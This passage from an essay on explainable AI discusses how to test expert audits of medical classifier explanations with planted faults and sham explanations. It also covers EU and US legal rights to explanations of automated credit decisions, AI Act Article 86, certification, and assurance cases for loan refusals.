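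This result is discouraging for explanations at the bedside, but it is weaker evidence about audits. The clinicians were diagnosing patients one at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for a fault in the model. The dermatologists in the skin audit compared hundreds of pairs and had no patient to treat. A pattern that looks like an oddity in one case can become obvious after fifty. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an audit would catch a planted fault.

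### When the advice is always right

Studies that report benefits from explanations often can't show that anyone would catch an error. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice clinicians received was correct, so anything that made them more willing to agree with it would have improved their accuracy, including a well-written but false explanation. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends testing with wrong advice.

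Many other studies measure whether people like an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who found heat maps understandable and trustworthy. Another randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual images reported the most understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, however, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong.

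A third study in the review measured accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heat map added, though this last increase could easily be due to chance. There is less evidence for language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that research on physicians who use these models has mostly examined whether the models' diagnoses are right, and has neglected how the explanations affect the physicians' decisions.

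An explanation is plausible if it fits what the expert knows about the disease, and correct if it names what drove the output. The skin audit shows that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but some of the others were better at recognising melanoma. A physician who chose the classifier whose preferences seemed most sensible would have chosen the wrong one. A correct explanation of the model can also lead a reader to a false belief about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may take a plausible association for a cause, as nearly happened with asthma and pneumonia.

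### Designing an informative review

A review is informative if its result would have differed for a bad explanation or a bad model. Planting faults is the most direct way to test this. Reviewers should also receive sound models, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault.

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 classifiers have a serious hidden fault, and reviewers reject 60% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. They reject 12 faulty classifiers and 24 sound ones, and approve 8 faulty and 56 sound ones. One in eight of the approved classifiers is still faulty, compared with one in five before the review, so the expert panel's approval adds fairly little assurance. Without planted faults, nobody would know these rejection rates.

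Measuring such rates well takes many planted faults. If reviewers find 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The rate also applies only to similar faults, since reviewers who find a hospital tag may still miss a blurred background. An auditor who can't retrain the model can at least include cases the model got wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the features that contributed most to right and wrong predictions, though it warns that the two sets may overlap.

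Sham explanations are the equivalent of a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses with the help of a model. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the model's reasons, giving each feature another feature's score. Experts had first checked that none of the shuffled reasons made medical sense. If clinicians decide just as well and feel just as confident with shuffled reasons, any benefit from the real reasons did not depend on those reasons being correct. For generated images, a sham could be a pair whose differences do not change the classifier's output. If dermatologists confidently explained such pairs, it would show how much meaning they can find in differences that do not affect the classifier.

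Reviewers can also be tested on how well they predict the model's output on new cases. Someone who understands DeepDerm should be able to predict which of two new images it will score as more malignant. A reviewer who guesses on 50 such pairs will get about 25 right, and has less than a 2% chance of getting 33 or more. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for this kind of prediction.

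A dermatologist who had never read the explanation could often predict a good classifier's output by diagnosing the lesion herself. The test should therefore include cases where the explanation and medical knowledge lead to different predictions. For ModelDerm, one could show two dermoscopic images that differ only in how dark the lesion is. A reviewer who trusts the audit would expect the more malignant output for the paler lesion, while one who relies on medical training would expect it for the darker lesion. A comparison group without the explanation would show how much of the score comes from medical training alone.

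Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose that two dermatologists each report a darker lesion in 80 of 100 pairs and agree on 84 pairs. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

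The reviewers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a kappa of 0.5. A low kappa means that at least one reviewer is unreliable. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, because two dermatologists with the same training may overlook the same thing. Agreement after a discussion, as in Google's panel, is even weaker evidence that the reviewers are right, because the panel members had read one another's notes.

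| | Skin audit | Google's panel | Retinal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | No | No | No |
| Sham explanations | No, but the order hid which classifier a pair came from | No | No, but real images served as a comparison |
| Predicting outputs on new cases | No | No, though clinicians guessed the direction of one effect | No |
| Measured agreement | Between each dermatologist and each classifier | No, the panel sought consensus | No, but each reader's accuracy was scored |
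| Check that doesn't rely on generated images | Image colour | Plots of the patient data for one attribute | None |

The skin audit could have included a planted fault with a little extra work. DeGrave and colleagues had to retrain the SIIM-ISIC classifier anyway, because the original was too large to analyse. They could have trained another copy on images with a coloured sticker beside most of the melanomas, and mixed its pairs in with the rest. The dermatologists could have reported the sticker in the free-text box they already had.

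## What law and standards ask of an explanation

European law requires a bank to explain an automated refusal to the person it refused. The leading case on this duty concerned a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The law doesn't require companies to test their explanations with planted faults.

### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in court as CK, because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. CK asked how the company had reached that assessment. The company replied that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score showing very good credit standing. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

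The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the calculation. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could understand either well enough to contest the decision.

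The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual about the model, and anyone with the software can test it. But the ruling doesn't require such explanations or specify which data to vary and what to hold fixed. In Beckers's loan example, a bank could tell the applicant that she needed an income of 100,000 or one of 85,000, depending on whether her savings stay fixed, and a court might accept either answer. Baron's crooked bank could still leave race out of its counterfactuals, but it would have to disclose that it had used race.

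The Vienna court also asked whether CK was entitled to check the explanation. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have recalculated her score and seen whether the rule fitted other people's scores. The Court of Justice answered that she may check her personal data and that the company must explain why its two results differed. A false explanation is therefore a breach, but the ruling doesn't guarantee applicants the means to detect one. CK had grounds for suspicion only because a company had refused her despite an excellent score.

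If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access is incompatible with the GDPR. An authority that has the formula could properly check the explanation by running the formula on the applicant's data, but the judges asked it only to balance the competing interests, not to test whether the explanation is true.

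An older rule, Regulation B, requires American lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary has long suggested choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. For a model that adds up separate points for each feature, these are the features with the most negative marginal Shapley values. Like Shapley values, these reasons don't show what would have changed the decision.

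### Article 86 and the new credit rules

Two newer European rights also cover decisions that people make with the help of software. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, an applicant has this right whenever her assessment involves automated processing. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), she may request human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the decision. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports that refused applicants in France can now ask for an explanation and a human review.

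The other right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system if three conditions hold:

- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Critical infrastructure is on the list but exempt from this right.
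- The decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Those that software makes alone | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Those based on a listed high-risk system |
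| Is the explanation causal? | It can be, if it shows how different data would have changed the result | Partly, since it covers the effect of the processing on the decision | Partly, since it covers the system's role |
| What it describes | How the software used the data | The software and its effect on the decision | The whole procedure, including the people in it |
| Who checks it | An authority or court, if there is a dispute | A person at the bank, if the applicant asks for a review | Article 86 names nobody |

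A bank might try to satisfy Article 86 by writing, "Our system scored your application, and a loan officer considered the score along with your income and debts." This could be true of every applicant the bank refused, and none of them could learn from it what would have changed the outcome. BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues on behalf of European consumer groups that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, which the bank's sentence would not. A counterfactual about the whole procedure is also harder to test than one about software, because nobody can repeat the loan officer's decision exactly with one fact changed.

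None of the three rights requires an explanation to make a claim about the world, such as whether people with low incomes default more often. An applicant can learn exactly how a score was produced without learning how well it predicts defaults.

### When Article 86 applies

The starting date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is unclear. Before the law changed, the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies.

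But the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system has that status before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The amended Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt an old credit model from Article 86 for as long as the bank doesn't change its design significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design of their systems stays the same.

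The dispute may matter little for loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical impact, partly for this reason. The dispute could matter more in hiring, where a manager often makes the final decision, so the GDPR's rule about decisions made by software alone may not apply. The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the changes to the AI Act had become law.

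### What existing certification covers

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Among the systems in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric ones, such as face recognition, so the developer of a credit model will assess its own product. The requirements it will have to meet cover matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, but they don't include a test of whether the explanation given to an applicant is true. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the technical standards for these assessments are still unfinished.

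One international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), deals with explanations directly. It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and gives guidance on when each is suitable. An auditor could use it to choose a method. But its stated scope is description and guidance, so a bank that followed it could justify its choice of method without having proof that any particular explanation is correct.

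Medical-device reviewers mainly ask whether a product is safe and performs as intended for a stated use. The maker of a skin-cancer classifier generally doesn't have to prove why it calls a mole malignant. However, the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from device review if physicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, though not software that analyses medical images. The law has no test of whether the stated basis actually drove the recommendation.

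The US Food and Drug Administration also lets manufacturers describe planned updates and how they will test them, so that they don't have to apply again for each one. This works for performance, because a manufacturer can show that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one. It doesn't work for explanations. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining can reverse the ranking of two correlated features even when accuracy stays the same.

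### An assurance case for one refusal

An assurance case supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The nuclear, railway and military aviation industries have used such cases for decades to argue that their systems are safe. The method suits explanations because the author must write down every step between the evidence and the conclusion.

This example again uses Beckers's applicant, who has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. The bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. The claim is that the bank refused her because her income was 75,000 rather than just over 85,000, given that she saves 30% of any extra income. The last two columns show what happens to each part of the claim if the bank retrains its model or borrowers start saving less.

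| Smaller claim | Evidence | Checker | Model retrained | Borrowers save less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank used her correct income and savings | Payslip and bank statement | The applicant | Stands | Stands |
| No employee changed the result | Decision log | A loan officer | Stands | Stands |
| The software refuses 75,000 with savings of 25,000 and approves 85,001 with savings of 28,000 | Two recorded runs and a hash of the software | Anyone with access to the software | Lapses | Stands |
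| With income and savings fixed, no other entry can change the decision | A solver's proof | An independent proof checker | Lapses | Stands |
| She would save three tenths of any extra income | Records of customers whose incomes rose | A credit analyst | Stands | Lapses |

All five smaller claims could be true and the main claim could still be false. For example, the bank might have reached its lending limit for the month and refused everyone who applied that day. A reviewer has to look for gaps like this as well as check the evidence.

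It is easy to write a bad assurance case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A bank that writes its own assurance case is also tempted to assume what the case is meant to show.

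Suppose the bank retrains its model, and the new version counts savings four times instead of five. The applicant, who has raised her income to 85,001 and her savings to 28,000, applies again. Her total is now 85,001 + 4 × 28,000 = 197,001, and the bank refuses her. Starting from her old position, she would have needed an income of about 97,700. The explanation of the first refusal is still true, because it describes the old version, but the advice she took from it is out of date. If the bank has deleted the old version, nobody can check the explanation.

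Suppose the model stays the same but prices rise, and she can save only a fifth of any extra income. She then needs an income of just over 87,500 instead of 85,000. The bank can detect retraining at once from a changed hash, but none of its files change when people save less. A certificate that includes a claim about borrowers therefore needs an expiry date, or someone assigned to keep checking that claim.

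The AI Act deals more directly with changes to the system than with changes in the population. A significant change to the design of an older high-risk system triggers a full assessment, though it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. Providers will have to monitor their systems in use, and the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027.

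### Explanation or performance

Afroogh and colleagues would certify how well a system performs and leave opaque models unexplained. Medicine has a good precedent in aspirin, which physicians prescribed for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain, because they could see that it did. The ethicist Alex John London made this comparison in 2019 and argued that carefully tested accuracy can matter more than explanation in medical AI. A trial that randomly assigns patients to physicians with or without a diagnostic tool measures what patients care about, and its results reflect any mistakes physicians make when using the tool.

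Certified explanations can also mislead. The loan rule above could pass every check of its software and still predict repayment very badly. Expert reviewers miss faults at rates that hardly anyone has measured, so their approval may make a bad model seem more credible than it is. And a company that must explain thousands of refusals will tend to choose the cheapest method that the regulator accepts. SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

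The case for explanations is stronger in lending, where performance is hard to measure. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 665 of those borrowers repay. The bank knows that 95% of its borrowers repaid, but it never finds out how many of the 300 rejected applicants would have. With the same 95% repayment rate, its model could have been right about 905 of the 1,000 applicants, if 60 of those rejected would have repaid, or only 725, if 240 would have.

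The unmeasured mistakes may affect people with short credit histories most. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) notes that models may err when they judge these applicants from other kinds of data, and concludes that the models need to be transparent and applicants need a way to challenge a rejection. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her over a debt she has already repaid can correct the record, however accurate the model is on average.

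Performance certificates also depend more on the population than explanations of software do. An accuracy figure from a good year may be wrong once a recession raises default rates, but a proof about which entries can change a decision does not depend on the economy.

A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore want a trial first, provided the trial tests the decision the hospital intends to make. For example, an accurate forecast of pneumonia deaths under existing care would not show that patients with asthma are safe at home. For loan refusals, regulators could reasonably require banks to certify the claims about their software now, since recording two runs and a hash takes very little effort. A bank that prefers to rely on performance could lend to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and count how many repay. It would have to accept some extra defaults and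 would still owe an explanation to the applicants it refused.
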